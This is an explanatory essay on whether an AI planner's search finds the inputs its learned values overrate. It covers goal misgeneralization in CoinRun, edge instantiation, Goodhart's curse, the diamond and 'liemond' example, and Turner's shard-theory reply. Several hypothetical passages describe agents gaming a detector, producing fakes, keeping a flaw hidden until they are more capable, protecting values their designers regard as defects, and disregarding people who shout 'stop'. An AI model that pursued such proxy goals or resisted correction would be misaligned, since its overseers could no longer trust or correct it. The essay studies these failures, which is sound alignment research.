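# When an AI Plans Against Its Own Learned Values: Whether Search Finds the Inputs Where Those Values Err

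## Learned values, search, and two ways a goal can go wrong

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose what to do by planning. They generate many possible plans, predict the outcome of each, and carry out the one that scores highest. The system often learns its scoring rule from experience, and what it learns is rarely quite right. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its researchers disagree about what a strong planner will do with a slightly wrong scoring rule. Some argue that its search will seek out the plans that the rule scores wrongly, so that the system in effect attacks its own values. Others think this follows only from a mistaken picture of how agents choose.

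### An agent that makes diamonds

Diamonds are a common example in this debate. Alex Turner picked them in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) because making diamonds avoids the complexity of human values but still tests whether anyone can align an AI with a chosen goal. Several small-scale versions of such an agent have learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which generates a new world for every game. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whose team trained one of them on videos of human play, called collecting diamonds "a very hard task" in Scientific American.

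Suppose an agent runs a small laboratory for growing diamonds. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and comes to favor those that bring more of a numerical signal called reward. A detector at the end of the production line sends a reward of 1 for each stone it registers as a diamond.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A policy can be a network that outputs an action immediately, or it can contain a long computation. The agent also has a world model, which predicts the situation an action will lead to, and a learned value function, which takes a situation and returns a single number estimating how much reward will follow. Reward and value can differ a great deal. For example, a laboratory with a freshly repaired press and no stones in the tray earns no reward now but has a high value.

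A search over plans puts these parts together. Say the agent must choose between running a worn press once more and stopping to repair it, and say that it discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. The world model predicts that running the press yields one diamond and leaves a nearly broken machine, a situation to which the value function gives 3. The plan scores 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Repair yields nothing now but leads to a situation worth 6, so it scores 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the agent repairs the press. For a plan of k actions, with predicted rewards r₁ to rₖ, a discount factor γ and a final situation sₖ, the score is

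r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ),

where V is the learned value function. The last term stands in for everything beyond the planner's horizon, which is why so much depends on it.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, works this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not give it the rules of any of the games. One part of its network turns recent observations into an internal state. Another takes that state and a candidate action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state. A third estimates the value of each imagined state and produces a policy, which suggests moves to consider. MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures and returns more often to branches that have scored well or that the policy favours. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that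 a naive search could instead take the sequence of actions with the highest value. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in the Atari video games. It then picks an action with a probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it, observes what happens, and searches again from the new position.

Searching harder means generating more candidates or selecting among them more strictly. This mostly helps in games. For example, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given the rules.

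### Reward, value function and reward model

People often speak loosely of "the reward" when they mean what an agent is after, but the reward that trains an agent and the value function by which it chooses are separate objects. Training ties them together through updates such as

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where s is one situation, s′ the next, r the reward in between and α a small step size. If the old estimate for s is 4, the reward is 1 and the next situation has a value of 6, then the bracket holds 1 + 5.4 − 4 = 2.4, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.24. Over very many steps this pulls the estimates toward the reward that actually arrives, in the situations the agent actually meets. For other situations the network extrapolates. And once training stops, the detector could fall silent for good and the value function would go on choosing plans.

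Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), distinguishes the designers' intentions, the reward function and the learned value function, so a goal can go wrong in two places. The designers of the diamond agent want real diamonds, but their detector may register any stone that scatters light as a diamond does, which is a gap between intention and reward. There may also be a gap between reward and value, if the value function has come to track something other than the detector's signal, such as the presence of clear stones in the tray. Byrnes is writing about a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does, but the distinction applies to any agent with these parts. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* similarly distinguishes a policy's goals from the reward function that trained it, since the goals also depend on the policy's internal representations.

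The value function is also distinct from the world model. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes that run side by side, one for "is" and one for "ought". Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

A reward model is a separate network that learns from human judgements and then scores an AI's outputs, usually during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the usual procedure with a hypothetical programming assistant. Human programmers compare two of its proposed code changes and say which is better, a network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to propose changes that the network scores highly. The reward model is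 outside the agent, like the diamond detector, while the learned value function is inside the agent and is used when it chooses what to do. Here, "scorer" means anything that a search tries to score highly on, whether it is inside or outside the agent.

### What counts as an error

Suppose the diamond agent has a third option, which is to fill the tray with polished glass. The value function learned its estimates from situations in which a tray full of bright clear stones meant a productive laboratory, so it gives this one a 9. The plan scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than the repair. The glass-filled tray is an adversarial input, meaning one that a selection process picks for its high score although it is poor by the standard the score was meant to track. The term comes from work on deliberate attacks, but a search that ranks plans by score can select such inputs without any hostile party.

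Choosing the glass can be an error by the agent's own standard or only by its designers' standard. Suppose the agent values diamonds and rates the plan highly because it falsely predicts that the stones will be diamonds. This is an error by the agent's own standard, and the agent would lower its rating if it saw the results of a hardness test. But training may instead have left the agent valuing bright, clear stones as such. It may then know that the stones are glass, and a hardness test would not change its rating. In that case the plan is an error only by the designers' standard, because the agent doesn't value what they meant it to value, and it has no reason of its own to correct the error.

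More intelligence helps with errors by the agent's own standard, since a better world model makes fewer false predictions. It does not correct values that differ from what the designers intended. In a thought experiment that Byrnes borrows from the writer Scott Alexander, aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant humans to eat their children. People would understand the intention and refuse to adopt it. An agent might even protect a value that its designers regard as a defect, much as a person avoids a first cigarette so as not to start wanting them. Byrnes points out that such avoidance is always good from the agent's point of view, whatever its programmers think of it.

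### Edge instantiation

Bill Hibbard, an early writer on how to give AI good values, suggested building AIs with the goal of making humans smile. Smiles would stand for happiness, and a system could learn to recognise them from pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, replied that a powerful enough AI with that goal would cover everything it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

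The reply is more about maximization than about smiles. If the score rises with the number of smiling faces, the best plan is to make as many as possible, which means making each one as small as possible. The goal left size open, so maximizing the count pushed size to its limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that optimizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. The diamond agent has the same trouble if its score counts stones, because the best plan is then to make stones as small as dust.

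Yudkowsky calls this edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that the designers did not have in mind. This is a stronger claim than that instructions are ambiguous. An ambiguous goal admits many solutions, and one picked at random might well be normal. But a maximizer picks the highest-scoring solution, and the odd cases are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

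Obvious repairs tend to move the problem elsewhere. Suppose an AI must fill a cauldron and its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the building. The designers then switch to a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. But the AI can still raise the *probability* of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%, for instance by building helpers that keep refilling it, so a maximizer will. If the designers forbid helpers, the best remaining plan may be extreme in some other way. How bad this gets depends on what the AI can do. An AI that maximizes smiles but can only tell jokes will amuse people, and its designers will see no problem until it can do more. These examples are hypothetical, and the argument is about strong optimizers.

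### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, has been studied in experiments. Shah and colleagues define it as a case where a system that received correct feedback in training keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves in a way that fits some goal other than the intended one. The system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires; otherwise it has simply broken down. They describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert partner showed the way. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and kept incurring penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires only behaviour that fits a goal, not an inner desire or an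 explicit search.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) state the same idea more formally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two explanations for a stretch of behaviour, an agent pursuing some reward and a device following a fixed rule. If the agent explanation is more probable on average and the true reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal.

Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently and ran to the end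 of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but in training going right had always earned as much as getting the coin, and the agents learned to go right. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents did much better.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured how little the coin mattered to the agent. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

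Langosco and colleagues also examined the learned value function. Each agent had a policy and a value function that were trained together, with the policy learning to reach what the value function rated highly. Across 950 images from the game, the value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the value function had also learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value function gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, but the policy continued through the wall all 114 times it got there.

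Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. A diamond agent that fools its detector is gaming the specification. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, does badly on its own training reward whenever it misses the coin. *Reward Function Design* (2025) warns, however, that both terms have conflicting definitions. The experiments also don't show how common goal misgeneralization is, because researchers designed many of them to produce it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own examples.

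The CoinRun agent's policy network chose each move directly, without search, and running to the right is not a weird extreme. The tiny smiley faces need a powerful search, but a hand-written count of smiles would produce them as readily as a learned one. A planner like MuZero could use a value function with the same defect as the one in CoinRun and search thousands of imagined futures for whatever that function rates highest. In a game with a few buttons, the highest-rated outcome is probably still reaching the wall. With more options, it could be something that the designers never imagined and the training levels never contained. If an agent searches hard for whatever its learned values rate highest, do goal misgeneralization and edge instantiation become the same failure?

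## The argument that a planner will find the errors in its own values

The diamond agent would fill its tray with polished glass because its value function overrates the glass and nothing else scores as high. Some alignment researchers expect any strong planner with slightly wrong values to end up making choices like this. Their argument has five premises:

1. The agent learns its value function from limited data.
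2. The value function overrates some inputs, meaning that it scores them far above their worth to the designers.
3. The space of possible plans is large enough to include plans that lead to those inputs.
4. The agent searches this space and keeps the plans that score highest.
5. The agent is able to carry out some of the overrated plans, and they score higher than any good plan.

It follows that the agent carries out an overrated plan. If the search is perfect, this is immediate, because the agent picks the top-scoring plan and that plan is overrated. The dispute is about the premises, any of which could fail for a real agent.

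### How learned values come to contain errors

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky 2008) gives the best-known argument for expecting errors, in response to Hibbard's proposal for AIs that value human smiles. The argument starts by counting the concepts a learner could acquire. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A concept divides the pictures into those that fall under it and those that don't, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the number of pictures. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, so examples alone would single out one concept only after someone had labelled every possible picture. A real learner has to choose among the many concepts that fit its examples, and it does so by its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations to others.

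He also retells a story, possibly a legend, about a network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network learned from 50 photos with tanks and 50 without, then classified 100 new photos correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photos with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

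The count shows that the examples don't determine where a network will draw a boundary, but it can't show that a particular network will draw one in the wrong place, because the same count applies to every concept that networks learn successfully. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a firmer conclusion, that training never yields a model that exactly satisfies its objective in any realistic setting. It cites three ordinary sources of error: a network may be unable to represent the right function, a finite sample may be unrepresentative, and training may stop short of the best fit.

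But an inexact value function isn't enough for the argument about planners, which needs the function to overrate some plans relative to others. If it gives every plan two points too many, the ranking and the choice stay the same. Bakshi and Bose (2026) make this point about robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*, where they note that an error shared by all the candidate plans has no effect on the search. Underrating plans makes the agent miss some good opportunities, but doesn't lead it to choose strange plans. A value function that reliably gave low scores to anything unfamiliar might contain many errors and still give a search nothing to exploit.

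### Whether the search gets to them

The number of plans grows very quickly with their length. An agent with 5 possible actions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion plans. But in a simple game, most sequences of button presses lead to much the same few outcomes. A laboratory agent that can order materials, write software and hire people can reach many more kinds of outcome, including some that nobody thought to put in its training.

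The search must also be strong enough to find the overrated plans. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 leads to an outcome that the value function badly overrates, and that the agent draws its candidates at random. If it examines 100 plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding at least one of these. With the same value function, the chance rises to about 63% for 10,000 plans and is nearly certain for 100,000. A search that only considers plans resembling those that worked before could examine far more and still find none.

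An agent might also manage without this kind of search. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that flawed values are a real problem for a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals, but that nobody needs to build such a system. Turner goes further and denies that a competent agent would aim for a high score.

Finally, the overrated plans have to score higher than the good ones. Yudkowsky calls the general tendency Goodhart's curse, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The claim is that a powerful search for high-scoring outcomes will tend to find ones whose score exceeds their true worth. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, nobody has yet given a convincing account of exactly when this happens. If the best real options are better than the rest by more than the size of the errors, the search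 will still pick a good one. The smile maximizer offers a clue about when it won't. A world of truly happy people would be a local peak of the score, because it would contain more smiles than usual. But tiny molecular faces, which are worth nothing, could provide vastly more smiles and so form a much higher peak.

### Tree search as the adversary

Suppose the diamond agent plans by tree search, much as MuZero does. An action network proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a value network scores them.

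Suppose one proposed action is to order a crate of glass. The predicted situation, a laboratory with an unopened crate, gets an ordinary score. One step later, the predicted tray is full of clear stones and the value network returns a 9. The search passes this score back up the branch and runs more of its remaining simulations there. It tries a larger crate, a better polish and a brighter lamp over the tray, and keeps each change that raises the score, so the agent refines the glass plan as thoroughly as it would a good one.

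In this argument, the search acts as an adversarial attack on the value network, and the other two networks contribute to it. A more accurate world model makes the attack more effective because it predicts more reliably which arrangement of glass will look brightest.

Training removes some errors. If the agent tries the glass during training and the designers mark the result as bad, the next updates lower the value network's estimate for trays of glass. But these updates may change only the value network, in which case the search continues as before and can find the next overrated outcome. The errors that survive training are the ones the search did not find during training, and a new environment or a longer search can expose more of them. An agent that keeps learning after its release can also keep correcting its values, if something still marks the bad outcomes as bad.

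A planner can find the errors in its own values without any malice. The search contains no record of what the designers wanted, so it can't set out to frustrate them. Suppose a plan's score U is its true worth V plus an error e. A plan can then score high because V is high or because e is high, and sorting plans by U doesn't distinguish the two. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a genie that seems to look for loopholes in every wish. The genie does this not because it is evil but because it looks for very high values of U, where U is most likely to have diverged from V. Stuart Russell took a similar view of the danger. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, his main concern was AI's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness".

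Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed planners replacing good plans with bad ones. The planners used a world model to predict the result of each sequence of actions, and scored the sequence by how close that result came to a goal image. One common planner sampled 300 sequences, kept the 30 best, sampled new ones around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round. In a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. In all 61 problems where they could directly compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it, the failing plan had the better predicted score.

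The effect was large in only seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Those seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier round, while the other six lost at most 8%. One pairing of world model and planner lost 52% on the two-room task but nothing on two others, so the premises can hold in one task and fail in another. The errors were also in the world model, which predicted that the plans would reach the goal when they did not, so they were errors by the agent's own standard. The argument about values instead concerns plans that turn out exactly as predicted.

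### Maximizing a concept

The argument also applies to an agent without a separate value network. Suppose the agent has a learned concept of a diamond, a pattern of activity in its network that grows stronger the more diamond-like a thing is. If it rates each plan by how strongly the predicted outcome activates this concept, its top-rated plan will be the one that leads to whatever activates the concept most, which may not be a diamond. Training shaped the concept to separate diamonds from the other things the agent encountered. The concept can do this perfectly and still activate more strongly for some object that never came up in training than for a diamond.

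Something like this happens with image classifiers. Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of colored blocks until a standard classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, although the mosaic looked nothing like a cat.

The plans at issue change the outside world, and the agent's untampered diamond concept fires for the results. It doesn't follow that the agent will rewire itself so that the concept fires all day. When it considers that plan, its world model predicts a future with a tampered network and no diamonds, and its present concept hardly fires for that future.

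Hibbard replied to the example of the molecular smiley faces that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people can, and that tiny pictures of faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky agreed that a tiny face is trivial to tell from a human one, since the two images have different pixels. But telling them apart doesn't settle whether both count as smiles, because no pixel in an image marks it as a positive example. People reject the tiny face immediately because they know what they want smiles for, and that knowledge isn't in the training pictures.

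Some cases may have no answer in the data. Yudkowsky's example is a set of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. None of the pictures shows a person with a badly damaged brain whom life support keeps breathing, so a machine can't learn from them whether switching off the support is murder. Technology keeps producing such cases, and a planner that invents new technology will produce more.

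The strength of this argument today depends on what the agent learned from. Hibbard had in mind machines that learn from labelled expressions. A network also trained on a large amount of human writing about happiness might draw the boundary of what counts as happiness close to where people do. It would then overrate fewer outcomes, but the argument requires only one overrated outcome that the agent can reach and that scores high enough.

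### Diamonds and liemonds

In online discussions of the problem, a *liemond* is a fake diamond that an agent's values count as real but its designers would not. Suppose the diamond agent has a budget of 100, a diamond costs 10 to make, a liemond costs 1, and each adds 1 to the score.

| Plan | Cost | Score | Real diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 diamonds | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 diamonds and 50 liemonds | 100 | 55 | 5 |
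| 100 liemonds | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each diamond uses money that would have bought ten liemonds (fake diamonds), so replacing a diamond with ten liemonds always raises the score by 9. The maximizer therefore makes 100 liemonds and no diamonds.

The agent can prefer liemonds even if the value function tells them apart from diamonds. Suppose it correctly rates a liemond well below a diamond, at 0.2. Then 100 liemonds score 20, while the 10 diamonds still score 10. Because the agent can make 10 liemonds in place of each diamond, it will choose liemonds at any rating above 0.1. Below that, it makes diamonds and nobody notices the error. The best plan also changes if each extra copy adds less to the score. If the score were the square root of the number of diamonds plus the square root of the number of liemonds, the best plan would be 1 diamond and 90 liemonds. That is less extreme, but it still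 gives the designers only 1 diamond instead of 10.

The agent has made no mistake by its own standard. It knows what liemonds consist of and what they cost, correctly predicts that it will have 100 of them, and gets what it values. Thinking harder about its own reasoning would not help. Suppose it can consult an untrustworthy superintelligence, study how to make diamonds, or study how to make liemonds. A careful agent rules out the superintelligence, which might trick it, and then picks liemonds over diamonds because they are cheaper and it has no reason to regard them as worse. Similarly, a person who cares about saving lives might come to think that uploading people into a computer simulation would save a great many. Evolution "trained" that person only on people with bodies and genes, but the person would see the idea as a discovery, not a malfunction.

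The example assumes that the agent will notice liemonds and compare them with diamonds. Turner replies that an agent that learned to want diamonds would spend its effort looking for diamonds and would have no reason to look for liemonds.

### Why the unmentioned things suffer

A search for high scores does not account for whatever the score leaves out, but that alone would do no harm. The diamonds disappear because they compete with the liemonds for a single budget. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) claims only that optimization will "often" push unconstrained variables to extreme values.

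In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes this argument precise. The world has a number of features, each with a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. A proxy score rises with some of the features and does not depend on the rest. As optimization brings the proxy to its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest level. Lowering any that remained above its minimum would free resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes.

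In Neth's example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, the true value is x + y, and the resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leaves no beauty and a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for a society that began with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each (a total of 4).

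So extreme values don't always mean harm. Neth's condition for harm is that some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and that any world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than the present one. This seems plausible for many things that people care about but can't easily measure. Even then, the result concerns where optimization ends up in the long run and doesn't show how soon the damage begins. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that Russell's claim is likely when an optimizer pushes its chosen variables to unusual values, but less clear when they only need to reach ordinary ones. For example, an order for ten diamonds affects everything else much less than an order for as many as possible.

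### Why patches fail on this view

Once the designers see the liemonds, they can forbid them. If the next-cheapest fake costs 2, the agent makes 50 of those, which still scores higher than 10 diamonds. The designers forbid that kind as well, and the agent makes 20 of a fake that costs 5. Each ban lowers the score, but the agent makes no diamonds until every remaining fake costs more than a diamond. If there are 1,000 kinds of cheaper fake and the designers find and forbid 995, the agent will still make fakes if its search finds any of the other five.

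They could instead cap the score at 10. Ten liemonds would then score as well as ten diamonds and leave 90 of the budget unspent, so even a slight preference for spending less would lead the planner to choose the fakes.

Yudkowsky sums up this view as "there are no bandaids". In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce whatever it classified as a programmer saying yes. *Goodhart's Curse* presents two broader approaches as slightly more promising. Mild optimization stops short of pursuing the highest possible score, and a conservative strategy stays close to examples people have already approved. Both keep the agent away from most of the strange options. But somebody has to define "mild" and "close", and a strong search could find a loophole in the definition.

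Some of the bad plans used actions outside the range of the training data, so Tian and colleagues tried limiting their planners to actions within that range. In the two-room task, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 37%. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the planner found bad plans made entirely of permitted actions.

A different repair worked much better. It used a small network, trained to infer from the predicted situations which actions had led to them, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match. Success in the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%. The claim that patches always fail is therefore too strong, at least for errors in a world model, where a bad plan's actions can be inconsistent with its predicted situations. The liemond plan has no such inconsistency, because its actions really do lead to 100 liemonds.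 It is a bad plan only because the designers didn't want that outcome.

### Why the error can stay hidden

Suppose the agent has the original budget but doesn't yet know how to make liemonds for 1. The cheapest method it can think of costs 12 per fake, so it could afford only 8 fakes. It makes 10 diamonds each month instead, and inspectors test the stones and find them all real. Then the agent reads more chemistry, or gets a faster computer and searches longer, and finds the process that costs 1. The next month it makes 100 liemonds, although its values haven't changed.

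As with the smile maximizer that can only tell jokes, an agent's good early behavior is evidence about the options it can find, and much weaker evidence about what it would do with better ones.

A safeguard can also stop working as the agent learns more. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, designers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain formula computes from human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about the formula's answer and acts cautiously. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the formula's answer is to give people heroin, because that is what their brains most want. The formula was wrong from the beginning, but the AI didn't act on the error while it was uncertain about the answer. Now that it knows the answer, it learns nothing when people shout "stop".

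## The reply that values guide search and are not its target

In the argument so far, an agent's values are a score that its search tries to maximize. In 2022 Alex Turner replied in a series of posts, the first written with Garrett Baker, that capable agents needn't work this way and that designers shouldn't want them to. On his account, an agent's values guide its search, but the search doesn't aim for a high score.

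Turner agrees that nobody will find a scoring rule that stays reliable under a search through every possible plan, and that an agent running such a search would end up with a plan the rule wrongly scores highly. But he rejects looking for a flawless rule, because he thinks the need for one comes from a strange design and that a better design would avoid it.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high diamond rating

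In many proposals for safe AI, an actor suggests plans and a grader rates them. Turner and Baker call an agent a grader-optimizer if its main or only aim is a high rating from the grader. The grader could be a network or a formula. It could even be the rating Albert Einstein would give the plan after thinking about it for a while. The agent can't bribe or tamper with Einstein, since he is dead, but it can still look for plans that he would overrate.

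An agent can use ratings without being a grader-optimizer. Suppose a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He is using his ratings to try to have a fun day. If his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, he would accept a plan that he rated highly by mistake, even if it led to a dull afternoon.

Turner tells two stories about a diamond lover called Bill. In one, Bill finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, gives himself a few more seconds for other ideas, and drops a line of thought that he expects to waste time. He rates his options throughout, but he is trying to get his diamonds back. In the other, Bill is a grader-optimizer who lies on his bed and wants only to *believe* that he has diamonds. He has studied psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding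 himself.

The distinction concerns what the agent wants after training. Designers may well use a grader during training, for instance to reward the agent each time it touches a diamond. The rewards change the agent's network, and the resulting agent may care about diamonds without caring about rewards or grades.

Turner puts exhaustive search in the same class as grader-optimization. An agent that considers all possible plans and carries out the top-rated one has to evaluate the most deceptive plans, whatever its intended goal. He thinks both designs fail at every goal, even simple ones such as petting dogs, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, which suggests that the complexity of human values is not the cause. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.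 He also argues that grader-optimization works against itself, because the actor searches for flaws in the grader that the grader must guard against.

### Two children

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She has two options, both unrealistic. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him value-child. Or she can make him care about doing whatever *she* would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, in which case he is evaluation-child.

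For a while, evaluation-child's mother can't tell the difference. He uses a mental model of her to rate each plan, then does whatever it rates highest. Most good plans get an 8 or a 9. Then he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he works a little less and spends a little more time there. Later, when he is much smarter, he studies the model in detail and finds a plan that it rates ten million, which is to write a certain string of scribbles on an unused blackboard and tilt his head 63 degrees to the left. He cares only about the ratings, so he carries out that plan.

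Value-child gets smarter too, but he has no reason to look into scribbling, because it isn't hard work. Turner describes value-child's first morning at school, when his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during math and learn less. His new concern for hard work counts against that future, so he looks for an excuse to leave, asks one of them about problem 3 of the homework, and starts walking. He has acted to control what he will think about later because of how it would affect his work.

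The story gives value-child the right value from the start. Turner acknowledges this but says he isn't trying to get good behaviour by assuming it. He claims that a mind that cares about hard work could stay good as it grew smarter, while one that cares about evaluations of hard work almost certainly couldn't.

### Values as many small influences

For Turner, a value is a collection of influences on decisions, which he calls shards, each active only in some situations. A fondness for candy might consist of a few thousand small rules, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, starting to plan how to get some when hungry, low on sugar and within reach of it, and salivating when someone says "candy". Tens of thousands of rewarding experiences formed these rules.

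A value like this doesn't have to be perfect. The person would still like candy without the salivation rule. Similarly, an otherwise kind man might turn abusive whenever he enters one particular vacation home. As long as he doesn't start out there and knows about the problem, he can stay away and work on it. But when a search maximizes a scoring rule over all plans, a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the rule.

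The rules may also not supply a number to maximize. They push for some actions and against others, and they needn't combine into a ranking of all possible futures. Turner says that "maximizing" such a value, taken literally, is a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

Turner uses a comparison to show that the size of a difference in values doesn't determine the outcome. In it, two people are fanatical about diamonds, but one prefers pink stones and the other white. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds. He doesn't expect this of an AI that wants high *evaluations* of diamond plans, although on paper its goal is also only slightly different from wanting diamonds.

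Steven Byrnes objected that slack isn't special to shards. A grader could consist of a billion stored patterns, each with a grade, and rate a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns the plan resembles. Deleting a few of those patterns would hardly change the ratings. So Turner's examples of missing rules don't count against graders as such. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never learn and that face an enormous space of plans.

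### Why a reflective agent would avoid fooling itself

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one they overestimated. Turner doesn't think an agent can entirely escape this problem, called the optimizer's curse, but its severity varies. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects for next month, he may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal. The extreme version of the curse requires an agent to consider highly misleading plans, and few of those come up in everyday thinking.

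A reflective agent, one that can predict the effects of its own thoughts, also has a reason to avoid inputs where its values err. Choosing what to think about is an action, and the agent's values govern it like any other. Suppose the diamond agent can spend the next hour improving its process for growing diamonds or simulating a hostile superintelligence that would try to talk it into a bad plan. It predicts that improving the process would make its presses work better, while the simulation would convince it that the bad plan was wonderful and lead to few diamonds. Because it wants diamonds, it chooses to improve the process.

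Vivek Hebbar, who commented on the posts, suggested a more formal version. Suppose an agent evaluates plans by approximating some ideal standard, and knows that its approximation is imperfect. If it considers the plan "search very widely and carry out whatever I rate highest", it will predict that the search would select a plan that exploits flaws in its evaluations, so it will rate the wide search low. Turner liked the comment but doubted that people contain any ideal standard beyond their shards. That leaves a gap in his own version, since an agent can only try to avoid errors in its evaluations if there is something for them to be wrong about. Often there is, because the agent wants something in the world and can be wrong about whether a plan will achieve it.

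A correspondent gave Turner an example of a mistake that value-child might still make. The boy reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery could cure his distractibility, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed this could happen but noted that value-child isn't *looking* for plans he overrates. He also allowed that one shard can mislead another. For example, a person's taste for luxury might lead them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would stimulate the economy, so that the plan also appeals to their altruism. Turner expects smarter agents to settle such conflicts internally.

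### A planner that makes small changes

Turner wrote pseudocode for a planner of this kind. The diamond agent begins with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Its world model predicts the consequences, and its diamond shard scores them. The world model then generates five modifications to the plan. The agent predicts the consequences of each in turn and adopts the first one that the shard rates above the current plan. It then has the world model generate more modifications. When none of them is an improvement, the agent carries out its current plan.

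In the diamond laboratory, the agent might predict that the empty plan leads to no diamonds. Among the first five suggestions, repainting the walls also leads to none and running the worn press leads to one, so the agent adopts the plan to run the press. It then replaces that plan with a new suggestion to repair the press before running it, which has a predicted yield of six diamonds. If nothing in the next batch does better, the agent carries out this plan. A plan may also be to plan further, such as by searching for a better way to grow diamonds, possibly with a different algorithm.

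This search is far weaker than one over all possible plans, because it stops at the first plan it can't easily improve instead of looking for the highest-rated one. But it still needs numbers to compare. Turner says a value might not even order its outputs, yet his planner compares two outputs of the diamond shard at every step.

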